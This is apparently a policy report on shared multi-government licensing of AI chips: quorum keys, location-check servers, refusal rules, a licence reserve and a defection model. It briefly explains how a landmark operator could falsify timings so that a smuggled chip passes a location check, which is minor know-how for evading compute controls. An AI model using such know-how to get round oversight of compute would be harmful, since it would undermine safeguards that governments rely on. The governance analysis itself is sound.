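Random sampling can't reveal a flaw in the approved design, since every chip would match the plans. Baker and colleagues therefore call for checking both that the design is free of back doors and that the finished hardware matches it. The flexHEG report adds oversight of the factory, with cameras, staff from each major bloc, and random assignment of chips to independent testing centres.

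### Location servers

Ping-based location checks use trusted servers, which engineers call *landmarks*. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to run them, at a cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network. A chip that fails a check doesn't have to stop working, but Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would stop if they couldn't prove they were near a landmark.

If A's company ran every landmark near B, A could stop those chips by switching the servers off. A could also delay the servers' replies, which would be less visible because B's engineers might mistake the delay for a slow network. A signal needs at least 6.7 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. If chips had to show that they were within 1,000 kilometres of a landmark, a server that waited seven milliseconds before replying would make even a chip in the next room seem too far away.

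*International Security Applications* says the owner of the servers would have some control over where chips can run but couldn't single out particular devices. This would stop A from targeting one company in a city. It wouldn't protect B as a whole, because most of B's chips are in B. Shutting those off might also stop chips just across the border, which could make A's allies less willing to help.

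Landmarks are cheap enough that several states could realistically run them in the same region, and chips could accept a reply from any one of them. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that whoever controls a landmark can falsify its timings, so a single landmark could be used to make a smuggled chip pass the location check. If two of three landmarks had to agree, neither A nor a smuggler could succeed by controlling only one.

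B would be safer if a failed check never stopped a chip automatically. Key holders could still refuse a licence because of a failed check, but A would have to persuade enough of them to do so, and B could offer an inspection to show where the chips were.

### Updates, repairs and spare parts

A supplier can also harm a customer by withdrawing support. B's chips would keep running at first, but B would stop receiving security fixes and new drivers, the software that lets other programs use the chips. The old drivers would still work with old programs, but new AI software might need newer drivers, so the chips would gradually become less useful.

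Failed chips would probably be a smaller problem. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, B would need 450 replacements a year for its 100,000 chips, and a reserve of 2,000 would last more than four years. But the estimate is rough, because the centre replaced only about five chips a year, and it doesn't cover power supplies, cooling equipment or network switches.

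FlexHEG could increase this dependence. B's engineers couldn't open a sealed unit to repair it without setting off the tamper response. *International Security Applications* also proposes sending failed units to a trusted facility for destruction, so B couldn't salvage their parts.

The United States has already used software supply in a trade dispute. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, as the two governments carried out a trade agreement that also covered China's exports of rare earths. Washington could do this without a hidden switch because the leading suppliers were subject to its export rules.

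B could prepare by storing spare parts and insisting that the maker deposit its source code and repair manuals with a neutral party. The chips reject unsigned firmware, so B would also need a way to get repairs signed. If the firmware key were shared, engineers in C, D or E could write a repair without A's company, and their governments could sign it. Few engineers outside the company would know the chips well, though.

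### What a government can order

Under US law, the government can more easily forbid a company to help a foreign customer than make it attack that customer's chips. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed how quickly export controls can stop a service. Similar restrictions could stop a chip maker from sending updates or parts. Euronews' *US clamps down on chip 'loophole'* (2026) reports that a new Commerce Department rule targets foreigners' remote access to chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell, so the department's controls now cover how people use some chips as well as where the chips go.

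Forcing a company to sign disabling firmware would be more contentious. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to produce software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by a dead gunman. Apple refused, and in March the FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the order. A judge in New York had rejected a similar request. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence, but using it to order sabotage of a customer's chips would stretch that power considerably. A government might also secure a company's cooperation just by asking, if the company depends on it for export licences.

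Washington could restrict the operating licences themselves. In December 2024 the Commerce Department stated that export controls cover software keys that unlock particular hardware or renew permission to use it, which is almost exactly what an operating licence does. If A were the United States, an American company that signed or sent licences for B's chips would probably need the department's permission whenever exporting the chips required it. No court or regulator is known to have applied the rule to operating licences for AI chips.

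Sanctions could have a similar effect. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block many dealings with foreign countries, companies and people. If the president put B's data-centre operator under full blocking sanctions, Americans would generally be barred from providing it with services, which could include signing or delivering its licences.

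The quorum protects B only if enough key holders are outside A's legal reach. Avellar and Grunewald quote official guidance that under American export controls "the law follows the goods", so foreign companies that resell the chips can also be liable. The Commerce Department can impose civil penalties on them, and the Justice Department can bring charges and seek extradition. Washington would have a weaker claim over a licence that E's officials had signed on E's own machines. But if E had hired a company that also did business in the United States to run those machines, the company might stop signing rather than risk a penalty. A could then block B's licences even though E's government had never refused one.

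States should therefore run their signing machines themselves, or use companies with little to lose in A. They could also forbid local companies from obeying foreign orders to withhold signatures. The European Union passed such a law against certain American sanctions in 1996 and extended it to sanctions on Iran in 2018. Many large European companies left Iran anyway, because access to the American market mattered more to them.

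### What a dominant supplier keeps

Shared keys can prevent A from disabling chips through firmware without partners, if the keys cover every component that could stop the chip. Several independent landmarks can do the same for location checks. A would then need partners to use either method, as it does to block a licence. Inspection can make it very risky to install a hidden switch in most of B's chips, but it protects much less against flaws in a secret AI chip design.

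Neither remedy gives B another source of chips, parts and expertise, so A can still withdraw support and forbid its companies to deal with B, as it could if the chips had no licences. These measures usually work more slowly than refusing licences. Refusing 30-day licences could stop all 100,000 chips within a month, whereas B might lose about 450 chips in the first year of a ban on spare parts. A ban on new chips would do more harm over several years, as B's existing chips became outdated, and B could escape it only by finding or building another supplier.

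## Who should hold the keys and when they may refuse

The quorum sets how many governments must refuse before State B's chips stop. B's safety also depends on which governments hold the keys and when they have agreed they may refuse.

### Seven kinds of key holder

The table compares the candidates by what they might gain from misusing a key and who could put pressure on them. These are inferences from the candidates' positions, since nobody has yet held such a key.

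| Candidate | Possible gain from misuse | Who could put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting state | Trade or diplomatic concessions | Its own chip industry, which loses sales if buyers stop trusting it |
| State hosting the chips | Shelter for its own companies, or control over critics at home | Its largest companies, and states it depends on |
| Major bloc | Leverage over rival blocs | Few outsiders, but its strongest members can steer it |
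| Bloc of smaller states | Aid or investment in return for a signature | Any great power that trades with its members or defends them |
| International agency | Little | The states that fund it and appoint its head |
| Chip maker | Sales and a good reputation | Its home government and its biggest customers |
| Court or civil body | Little | The government of the country where it sits |

The exporting state will insist on a key, because it can refuse to ship the chips unless it gets one. The practical question is who should hold the other keys.

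In *Part III* of the flexHEG series, on international security, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider licences signed by the government of the place where a chip is used. This could help against smuggling and malicious use, but they warn that it would also give the government more power over individual users. For example, B's ministry could refuse a licence to a university that had criticised it. If any three of five signatures are enough, the ministry can't block the licence alone.

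If smaller states shared one key, as Aarne and Petrie propose, the bloc would need its own voting rule. Suppose 40 states share the key and each signature needs 21 votes. Every absent state then counts as a refusal. If ten are absent, A can block a signature by winning over only ten of the other 30. It would be safer for the bloc's secretariat to sign unless 21 members vote to refuse, because A would then have to persuade 21 governments to act openly against B.

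An international agency has no national industry to protect, but its independence depends on who controls its budget and appointments. A regional organisation might be a compromise. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that bodies under the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur could check compliance and handle disputes. One of them could also hold the smaller states' key.

Petrie would probably keep chip makers out of licence decisions because of a conflict of interest. A company might approve a customer to avoid the bad publicity of a denial. B has the opposite worry, that A's government could press the company to refuse, which is another reason to keep the decision away from the maker. Petrie would still let makers distribute approved licences from their existing servers, which would spare the regulator some technical work. But a distributor can delay delivery, so owners should be able to get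 the same files elsewhere.

Courts are well suited to reviewing disputed refusals, but not to approving 100,000 renewals a month. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a similar role for civil society groups, with formal seats in the oversight system, access to its logs and the right to challenge decisions before independent reviewers.

On this comparison, the best signers are exporting states, blocs that don't follow the exporters' lead, and a group of smaller states. The agency, the courts and the chip makers are more useful in other jobs.

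### What a second key did for Britain

When the United States supplied Britain with Thor nuclear missiles, each country held a key. The Royal Air Force operated 60 of the missiles at bases in eastern England from 1959 to 1963. In notes exchanged on 22 February 1958, the two governments had agreed to decide jointly whether to launch them. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

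Under the arrangement, neither government could fire a nuclear-armed Thor by the normal procedure without the other. It gave Britain no such lock on other American weapons. For the American bombers that also flew from British bases, Britain had only a political understanding that their use in an emergency would be a joint decision.

Britain's key also did not guarantee it a supply of parts. In 1962 the United States told Britain that it would stop supporting the missiles after 1964, and Britain retired them in 1963. Similarly, a key for its chips' licences would give B no say over spare parts, new firmware or AI services that run on computers in A.

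The keys also depended on a few American officers at British-run bases. A host determined to use the weapons might have overpowered those officers. Officials worried about this with several allies, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in National Security Action Memorandum 160. For licensed chips, the equivalent danger is that a host government opens the hardware.

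### Who decides in the draft schemes

The most detailed draft treaty on halting advanced AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts an Executive Council in charge, initially made up of the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of a technical body that handles daily work. The members also fund that body and can appoint and recall its director-general, so the body could hardly serve as an independent key holder.

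The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one. Either can withhold it, and the draft doesn't limit them to a list of reasons. Washington or Beijing could therefore block a Paris laboratory's training run to get something from France.

The draft lists remote deactivation among the possible ways to verify how chips are used, so that the council can switch chips off if it can't confirm compliance. The council needs consensus, so neither of the two voting countries could do this alone. But France has no vote, so it couldn't stop them if they agreed to disable its chips.

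The council also judges disputes. A government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the complaint, it goes to the council, where only the United States and China could block findings against themselves.

Scher and colleagues mention chip licensing only as an extra that negotiators might add to discourage withdrawal. New chips would need continuing approval from several parties, which could withhold it from a country that withdrew. Their draft omits licensing because they preferred to keep deterrence to a minimum.

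*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the "pause button" proposal, would let "a national regulator or treaty body" issue the licences, which would renew automatically in normal times. Its examples of grounds for refusal are that a chip has moved to a prohibited country, has links to a banned user, or "falls under new export control regimes". The last ground would undo most of B's protection, because if A writes the export controls, it can start a dispute over cars, issue a new control and refuse B's licences within days, all within the rules.

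| Proposal | Who decides | Vote | Chip licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, with room for others later | Consensus | An option left out of the draft, though remote deactivation is possible |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | A national regulator or treaty body | None set for licences | Included |
| Aarne and Petrie | Major states or blocs, with a shared key for smaller states | All sign new rules; one major state's signature might be enough for a licence | Optional |
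| *The Open-Weight Paradox* | A multilateral body, with no government, company or regulator in sole control | Several parties must agree to revoke a licence | Included |

### Rules for a legitimate refusal

None of these proposals contains a full procedure for refusing a licence, but several parts of one exist. Some are in the MIRI draft's article on "protective actions", the measures a state may take against forbidden AI work, including even military strikes on data centres. These rules can be adapted to licence refusals, which are milder than strikes but easier to disguise.

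| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| A closed list of grounds | Inference. Aarne and Petrie would limit agreements to genuine threats to international security, but give no list |
| Evidence | Scher and colleagues, who require "credible evidence" for protective actions |
| Notice that says what would end the refusal | Scher and colleagues, for protective actions |
| A deadline for each reply | Scher and colleagues, for complaints |
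| An appeal to an independent body | *The Open-Weight Paradox* |
| Continued supply during the appeal | Inference |
| Protection for essential services | Scher and colleagues, but only "wherever practical" |
| Compensation for wrongful refusal | Inference |

A workable list of grounds for refusal might have four entries: a training run above the agreed limit without a safety test, tampering with a chip, a false entry in the chip register, and refusal to admit inspectors. It would not include tariffs or a key holder's own export controls. Adding a ground should take as many signatures as changing the key list, and the new ground should apply only to later conduct. Otherwise A and its allies could add a ground to punish B for something it had already done.

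A list alone won't stop A from citing a training run as a pretext when it wants a tariff cut, so A also needs to produce evidence that somebody else can check. In the MIRI draft, a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the team. That is a good model, except that the council must agree to the inspection unanimously, so a member can block one on its own territory. For licences, the independent appeal body should be able to order the visit.

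The *notice* should identify the chips, the ground for refusal and the condition for ending it. This rule is borrowed from the MIRI draft, which requires a state taking protective action to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It is the most useful of the borrowed rules because if A gives its condition as "admit inspectors and halt the run", it will find it harder to ask for a tariff cut later.

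*Essential services* need more than a promise to spare them where practical. But if hospitals were exempt, B would be tempted to classify other data centres as hospitals, and a real hospital could rent its spare chips to an AI company. An exemption based on size is harder to abuse than one based on the owner's description. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. If the baseline rules allowed clusters of that size, many hospitals could keep their most urgent systems running. A national payment network might need a larger cluster, and could apply in advance for an exemption covering particular finished models.

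For services that don't qualify, slowing a chip is better than shutting it off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* would restrict a chip that misses a compliance check, but not shut it down immediately. Its broader penalties start with closer monitoring and an order to fix the problem, and only later include suspending certification or referring the case to an enforcement body.

Compensation rules have to treat honest mistakes differently from bad faith. If a government had to pay every time its evidence turned out to be wrong, it might ignore real warnings. A fund supported by all the key holders could cover honest mistakes, while a state that refused without a listed ground, or kept refusing after losing an appeal, would pay from its own deposit. Even then, the payment would mostly repair the damage, because a deposit of $100 million would not deter a government that expected its refusal to win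 a tariff cut worth $500 million a year.

### The uranium bank and a reserve of licences

A chip buyer that appeals a refused license may win, but its chips could stop working before the ruling. Buyers of nuclear fuel face a slower version of this problem. A country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons may have to shut down its reactors. Fear of this gives countries a reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

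The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to make fuel that could power a large city for three years. Its board approved the reserve in December 2010 as a supply of last resort. According to the IAEA, a member state qualifies if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it can't get fuel from the market, from another state or by any other means. IAEA rules also require the buyer to have, and be complying with, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check its nuclear material. World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* adds that the buyer must be in good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

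These conditions concern the buyer's situation and conduct, so a country doesn't have to prove that its supplier acted for political reasons, which would be difficult. A country that breaks the safeguards also can't use the bank to escape the consequences. Chip licensing could copy this by giving B emergency licences if it passed an inspection, whatever A's reason for refusing.

There is little evidence of how well the bank would work in a crisis. It became operational in December 2019, and the plant that hosts it later said that nobody had requested any of its uranium, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. That may be because the bank discouraged cut-offs or because the ordinary market was reliable enough. The bank also holds uranium, not finished fuel, so a country would still need a company to make it into fuel rods that fit its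 reactors.

In one possible licence reserve, the key holders would sign licences each month for the two months after the current one and deposit them with an agency outside both A and B. The agency would have no signing key, so it could only release licences it already held, and only for chips whose owner had appealed against a refusal and admitted inspectors. B's chips would stop within those two months only if a blocking group refused to sign and the agency also withheld its stock. A corrupt agency could give a company up to two more months to finish a forbidden training run.

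The reserve would work only with designs that accept stored licences, such as Petrie's 2024 firmware, and not with the 2025 security blocks.

### One refusal from complaint to outcome

In this invented case, licences need three of five signatures, the rules above are in force, and B's 100,000 chips are licensed until 30 June. B's AI company runs 20,000 of them as one cluster.

On 1 June, A files a complaint that the company is training a model above the agreed limit, citing power readings from the site. A says it will refuse July's licences for every chip in B until the run stops, and its allies C and D agree to do the same.

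The ground for refusal is on the list, but the evidence concerns only 20,000 chips. B appeals and invites inspectors to any site they choose. On 4 June the appeal panel rejects the refusal for the other 80,000 chips, and the agency announces that it will release the July licences for those chips if the key holders don't sign. B's banks and universities can keep using their chips until at least the end of July.

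Within the five days, B replies that the cluster is running hundreds of small jobs, not one large one. Inspectors arrive on 10 June. If A is right, the company could finish the forbidden model during the appeal, so the panel orders it to stop all training until the ruling. The inspectors stay to enforce this, because June's licences are already on the chips and nobody can recall them. With flexHEG, the chips themselves could block large training runs and let the small jobs continue.

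On 5 July the panel rules for B. The company's records and the inspectors' tests show about 400 separate runs, all below the limit. The power readings were genuine, so the panel treats the complaint as an honest mistake. The company had nothing else to run on the cluster, which stood idle for 25 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the fund owes the company $24 million.

A still won't sign. Its trade minister remarks that August's licences would be easier to discuss after some progress on cars. Until 5 July, A could say it was enforcing an agreed rule. This is now hostage use, because A no longer has a listed ground for refusing and its condition has nothing to do with the chips.

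C's government joined the refusal because of the alleged training run, and it doesn't want to defend A's car exports. On 8 July it signs August's licences along with B and E, and those three signatures are enough despite A's refusal.

The outcome depends on C. If C and D had both stayed with A, the agency could have supplied B through July and August, and B would have had a public ruling in its favour. But B's chips would still have stopped on 1 September, apart from the small clusters and exempt services.

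## The dispute over whether shared licensing is legitimate

In the invented case, State B's banks kept their chips because an agency held spare licences and C's government changed its mind. Some critics would object to licensing even if it always worked that well, because the banks would still need foreign governments' permission to use computers they had paid for. Supporters reply that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous training run, and that several governments are less likely than one to abuse that power. But supporters want licensing for different reasons, and an arrangement that satisfies one group can defeat another's purpose.

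### Fewer blanket bans on exports

According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), American officials have no reliable way to find out who holds an AI chip after export. They therefore apply broad restrictions, which affect many harmless customers and give foreign companies a reason to stop using American parts. Smugglers still evade these restrictions. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Investigators can take years to expose a shell company that can be set up in a few hours for a few thousand dollars.

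If those chips had needed a new licence every week, the United States could have stopped them within about a week of discovering the fraud. Buyers in China would presumably have paid less for chips that might stop working, which would have made smuggling less profitable. CNAS had also suggested rewarding chip makers that add such security features. For example, the Commerce Department could promise in advance not to extend export controls to new countries, or approve more sales to lower-risk customers in China.

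Officials could not have detected the smuggling through licensing, though, because the company in Malaysia could have kept requesting renewals and sending the licence files on to China. They would have needed a location check or a surprise inspection to learn that the chips had moved.

The promised reward is also unreliable if the government offering it keeps changing its policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises American chip policy as erratic. President Trump scrapped his predecessor's main export rule in May 2025 and has since relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while Congress has tried to tighten them. A buyer that accepted licensed chips under one president could be refused licences under the next.

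Shared keys would protect the buyer from that, but they would take away much of what export-control supporters want. If three of five states must sign each licence, the United States can stop a smuggled chip only if two other key holders also refuse. The other holders may not agree with American policy on China, and China might be one of them.

### A substitute for a trusted referee

Aarne and Petrie focus more on agreements between rivals. Two states might both want to limit dangerous AI development, but neither would let the other enforce the limit, and there may be no outside body that both trust to do it. FlexHEG could partly fill that role. The chips would enforce the agreed rules, and changing those rules would take a quorum, so no state could suddenly leave the agreement by rewriting them on its own.

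The guarantee would matter most to a state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI. Aarne and Petrie worry that such a state might use its military advantage before losing it, and think a lasting say over AI could reduce the temptation. They also argue that governments convinced AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons will impose controls anyway. FlexHEG could at least make those controls more transparent and more protective of privacy, and involve more states in them.

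B should prefer a shared scheme if every chip it imports would otherwise have an American off switch, but this argument gives it little reason to accept a shared scheme if it could otherwise buy chips without licences, as it can today.

FlexHEG would not remove the need for the referee either. A chip can count operations and enforce a size limit, but whether a computation is harmful often depends on what somebody does with the result. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this and think some rules would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party. For example, if a developer had to share each new model with other states before using it, somebody might have to hold a copy until both sides had kept their promises.

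### Vetoes for states that are behind

Aarne and Petrie also consider using licences to preserve the balance of power. In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power by refusing to sign. They do not expect blocs to refuse regularly, but the threat would give states that are behind a way to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They compare this to a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which rivals deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Refusing a licence would be much less violent than a cyberattack or an air strike.

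Shared licensing can be defended as fair because the leading state already has leverage over others, who depend on its chips and models, and a veto would give them some in return. They would also get that leverage early. A leading state would rather promise only that its AI won't threaten other countries' security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents, but nobody can list in advance every technology that might do so. If an unforeseen one appeared ten years later, the other states would be far behind and in a poor position to bargain.

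Whether such a veto amounts to hostage use depends on what the states agreed. Suppose B refuses to approve A's licences until A shares its best model. B is using the licences for their stated purpose if the agreement says they exist to keep the two sides roughly equal, but it is extorting technology if the agreement says they exist to enforce safety tests.

Even if the veto has an honest purpose, B could use it to win a tariff cut. A could refuse B's licences in return, and the side with more chips that need no licence could hold out longer. A veto limited to new kinds of training runs would do less harm because it would not affect A's hospitals and banks, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be harder to build.

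States without a key would gain nothing directly. Ansari cites research on the "Compute South" and "Compute Desert", countries with limited AI computing facilities or none, which already have little influence over how AI develops. Giving vetoes to a few major blocs would leave these countries in much the same position.

### Verification without an off switch

Another kind of agreement would use flexHEG only to produce evidence. Chips would prove, for example, that nobody had used them for an oversized training run, but they would keep working if the owner refused to provide the proof. Other states would then have to respond in some other way, probably by ending their own compliance. Aarne and Petrie point out that the owner would always know what the chip was proving and could decline an illegal request.

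This removes most of the hostage problem, because A has no licence to withhold. A could still accuse B falsely, but B's chips would keep running during the dispute.

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, proposes restraining AI mainly through monitoring. The plan would ban training above a set amount of computation and move all large clusters into data centres that other states can monitor. If states didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they could as a last resort switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm they are off. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

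However, Barnett also wants future chips to work only if they prove their location. That would bring back the off switch, since whoever ran the location servers could stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest a narrower exception, refusing licences only for chips that a government says it has lost.

### When would a state break the agreement?

Opponents of AI agreements often argue that states would cheat to win the race. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two rival states. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each state and use three other quantities:

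- U(W) is the value of winning the AI race, compared with keeping the agreement.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both states.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to break the agreement, or defect, would win the race that follows, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0, so the first defector gets an average of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). If this is below 1, keeping the agreement is better.

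Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. Multiplying 1.5 by the 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so the agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie consider 0.1 reasonable partly because of a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the risk would presumably be higher without coordination.

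They also give a level of risk above which defecting is never worthwhile, even for a state that is certain to win. Their formula, P(doom) above 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning, is wrong. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in their own condition gives P(doom) above 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, but their formula gives 67%, which makes agreements look less safe than they are. The formula makes agreements look much safer than they are when U(W) is 4, because it gives 25% and the correct threshold is 75%. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 result.

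| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | First defector's chance of winning must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | Below 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | Below 74% |
| 1.5 | 40% | Any value |
| 2 | 10% | Below 56% |
| 2 | 33% | Below 75% |
| 4 | 30% | Below 36% |

The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If winning is worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should defect once its chance of winning is just above 50%.

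The model may also explain why Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based only on verification to be more stable than rules built into chips. If monitoring quickly exposes a defector, the other state can immediately start using its own unrestricted chips, which keeps the defector's chance of winning near 50%. With built-in rules, a state might secretly find a way to unlock its chips. Its rival would then need time to do the same, so the defector could build a lead. A software flaw could make this worse by unlocking very many chips at once.

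Those unrestricted chips would also make the collapse of a verification agreement more dangerous, but in the model that extra danger makes defection less attractive. Aarne and Petrie think built-in rules would be more stable in one case, where a few hours of rule-breaking could bring a decisive advantage. In April 2025 they did not find that case particularly plausible.

Some of the simplifications favour cooperation. A government would probably rather lose to a foreign rival than see humanity destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3 (an invented figure) instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 68%.

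The limit would also fall if A might hold B's licences hostage. The model assumes an equal agreement worth 1 to both states. If B expected A to keep demanding concessions for licences, the agreement might be worth only 0.8 to B (this figure is also invented). B would then do better to defect if its chance of winning was above 59%. Protecting B from extortion could therefore help the safety agreement survive.

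Suspicion can also break an agreement that neither state wants to break. In the first example, whoever defects first has a 70% chance of winning. Defecting first is worth 0.945, slightly less than cooperating, but being second is worth only 0.405. On these figures, a state should defect first if it believes there is more than about a 9% chance that its rival is about to defect.

### Can one state's controls create trust?

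In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024), Vipra argues that controls imposed by the United States would increase suspicion. Vipra was mainly discussing proposals to make such controls a condition of export. CNAS had suggested that the controls could provide a "trustworthy verification platform" for later international agreements. Vipra thinks the platform would be trustworthy only in a technical sense, because other countries could not verify that the United States wasn't also making unmonitored chips for itself or keeping a secret back door.

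Vipra adds that states need some trust before they can reach an agreement, and that depriving other countries of a general-purpose technology is a poor way to build that trust. The START treaties are evidence against the first claim, since the two superpowers agreed to inspections while deeply distrusting each other. But both negotiated the treaties and accepted inspections of their own weapons, which supports Vipra's objection to controls that one state imposes on everyone else.

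Shared keys would answer the complaint about unilateral control, but they would not show B what A's factories were producing for A's own use. Aarne and Petrie would address this by registering chip factories and relevant data centres and overseeing production. A would have to accept inspections and put the same locks on its own chips. If A exempted its chips, as the American location-check proposal exempts chips inside the United States, Vipra's objection would stand.

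### Function creep

Second, Vipra warns of *function creep*, the extension of a law or technology beyond its original purpose. A police force might introduce facial recognition to find missing children and later use it for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government able to stop dangerous AI training could later stop any computing it found inconvenient, including the work of companies competing with its favourites.

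Even supporters of chip controls expect the controls to expand. CNAS argued in 2024 that export controls would have to grow in scope because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a dangerous capability. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, the same result would need about 11,000 chips in two years at the slowest rate and 28 at the fastest. An authority would therefore have to start restricting universities and small companies even if its purpose never changed.

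A quorum can block an expansion that only one or two governments want, but it offers much less protection against one that most governments like. The key holders might all welcome a rule that lets each refuse licences to its domestic critics, or one that protects established AI companies from new competitors. Ansari lists capture by such companies, suppression of academic and open-source research, and abuse by authoritarian governments among the risks of central control over computing.

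Aarne and Petrie would put the enforcement features only on specialised AI chips, not on personal devices. They also suggest that states write protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. Those protections would depend on courts that can overrule the government holding the key. In a country without such courts, a university refused a licence might have nowhere to appeal unless the international agreement let it complain directly.

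### How far a quorum answers Nvidia

NVIDIA compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car. It objects to single points of failure on the general principle that secure systems rely on several layers of protection, so that one flaw cannot make the whole system fail.

If a licence fails only when three of five governments refuse to sign it, one government cannot stop the chips alone, and neither can a thief who destroys one key. But every chip of a given design checks the signatures with the same circuits or software. An attacker who could make these reject valid licences could stop the chips without any government's help.

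Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors for each security block, which Ansari considers tight once engineers add defences against attacks that measure power use or deliberately cause voltage faults. Those defences would also take more design work. Using several kinds of block, as Petrie recommends, would reduce the danger of a shared flaw but give engineers more to check.

Unlicensed chips also have shared weaknesses, since they depend on firmware that the maker signs. But their owners can usually decline an update and keep using the chip, while an owner who declines the next licence for a licensed chip can no longer use it. This difference is the strongest part of the parking-brake comparison, and adding more key holders does not change it. B's government may have agreed to the scheme, but a bank in B that needs the chips had little choice.

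### An objection that engineering cannot remove

In a 2026 feasibility study, Ansari concludes that the main objection to remotely disabling chips is "political, not technical". Disabling chips gives whoever controls the switch leverage that many states will find unacceptable. Ansari rates the technology as needing research and development, but its political prospects as speculative, the lowest grade on the scale.

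Shared licensing would require more of states than nuclear inspections do. The IAEA inspects facilities with the consent of their governments and cannot switch off a reactor remotely, so states that accept its inspections have not accepted anything like a foreign off switch.

The political and technical problems overlap more than Ansari's phrase suggests. B's government could more easily defend a shared switch if its own engineers could check the chips for hidden functions, which they cannot yet do for a leading AI chip with a secret design. But even with perfect verification, the switch would give other governments a say over B's computers, and some parliaments would reject it for that reason alone.

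### Would rivals buy licensed chips?

A state that can make its own chips can refuse licensed ones. Vipra argues that the more useful AI is, the more a country cut off from foreign chips will spend on replacing them. China has made progress that some experts had considered nearly impossible under American export controls. China, India and the European Union have also supported RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out, which reduces dependence on companies such as Arm and Intel. Vipra does not think separate chip industries are necessarily bad, since they could give customers more choice and make large companies easier to regulate.

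Ansari cites a game-theoretic study in which Yoon and colleagues found that very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while very loose ones let smuggling continue. Experts disagree about how advanced China's chipmaking is. One assessment that Ansari cites is that China is generations behind in key areas such as the most advanced chip-printing machines, while another is that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

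B would probably use a mixture, perhaps with foreign licensed chips where their speed matters most and domestic ones for its banks, its army and anything else it could not risk losing. That would weaken a threat over car tariffs, but it would also weaken the safety rule, because a company in B could train a forbidden model on the domestic chips. A global limit therefore needs the cooperation of every state that can make AI chips in large numbers.

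Barnett recommends that governments delay the spread of chipmaking by exporting the necessary machinery only to countries likely to accept future verification. This would keep dangerous training easier to stop, but partly by keeping B dependent on foreign suppliers, and that dependence is why B fears licensing.

### Does the danger justify a power to stop?

Barnett argues for preparing early because some changes are almost impossible to reverse. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once it exists, its developer may be unable to prove that every copy is gone. Nobody knows exactly which training run will produce a model too dangerous to keep, so Barnett would build the means of stopping a run before governments are sure they need it.

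People inside the AI industry have begun asking for something similar. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 AI company employees urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving government the power to block risky training but opposed a general pause. These calls show that people inside the industry are also concerned about AI, but they do not show that the power should reach across borders or take the form of chip licences.

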